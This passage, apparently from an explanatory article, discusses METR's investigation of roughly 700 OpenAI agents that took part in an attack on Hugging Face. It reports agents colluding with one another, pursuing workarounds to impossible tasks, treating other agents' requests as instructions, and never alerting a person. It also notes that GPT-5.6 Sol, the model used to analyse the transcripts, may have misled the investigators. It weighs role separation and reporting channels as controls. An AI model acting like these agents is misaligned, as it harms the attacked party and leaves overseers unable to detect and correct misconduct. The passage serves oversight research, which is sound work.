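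OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that made contact, so the 90% can't be taken as the share of AI agents that would join any such scheme. The agents that made contact usually had an impossible task and were already looking for a way around it. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so they may have treated requests from the others as legitimate instructions. METR didn't investigate this.

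METR describes some agents that held back. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, and another continued but avoided the most damaging steps. A third asked the others whether it should email a stranger to request access to data, and dropped the idea when one of them objected. The objection had an effect because the agent had chosen to wait for an answer. The first agent's refusal didn't stop the activity, since the others could continue without it.

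Role separation makes each refusal more effective, because an approver that refuses to take part in a theft stops the payment, but at least one agent still has to refuse. If the preparer, the approver and the executor were each 90% likely to join and decided independently, all three would join 73% of the time. Copies of one model probably don't decide independently, which would raise the figure closer to 90%. An agent whose job is to find false drafts might be much less willing to join, but the incident provides no evidence about that.

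None of the agents METR studied alerted a person, and METR found only between three and six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A private reporting channel would help with the second problem, but the firm would also have to make reporting part of every agent's job.

METR reports several limits to its investigation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for a person to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Those copies made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also couldn't run the research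 model behind most of the agents.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report notes. The investigators didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has confirmed METR's count of the attackers, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The explanation of why those agents joined is less certain because it rests largely on one AI model's reading of what other agents wrote.
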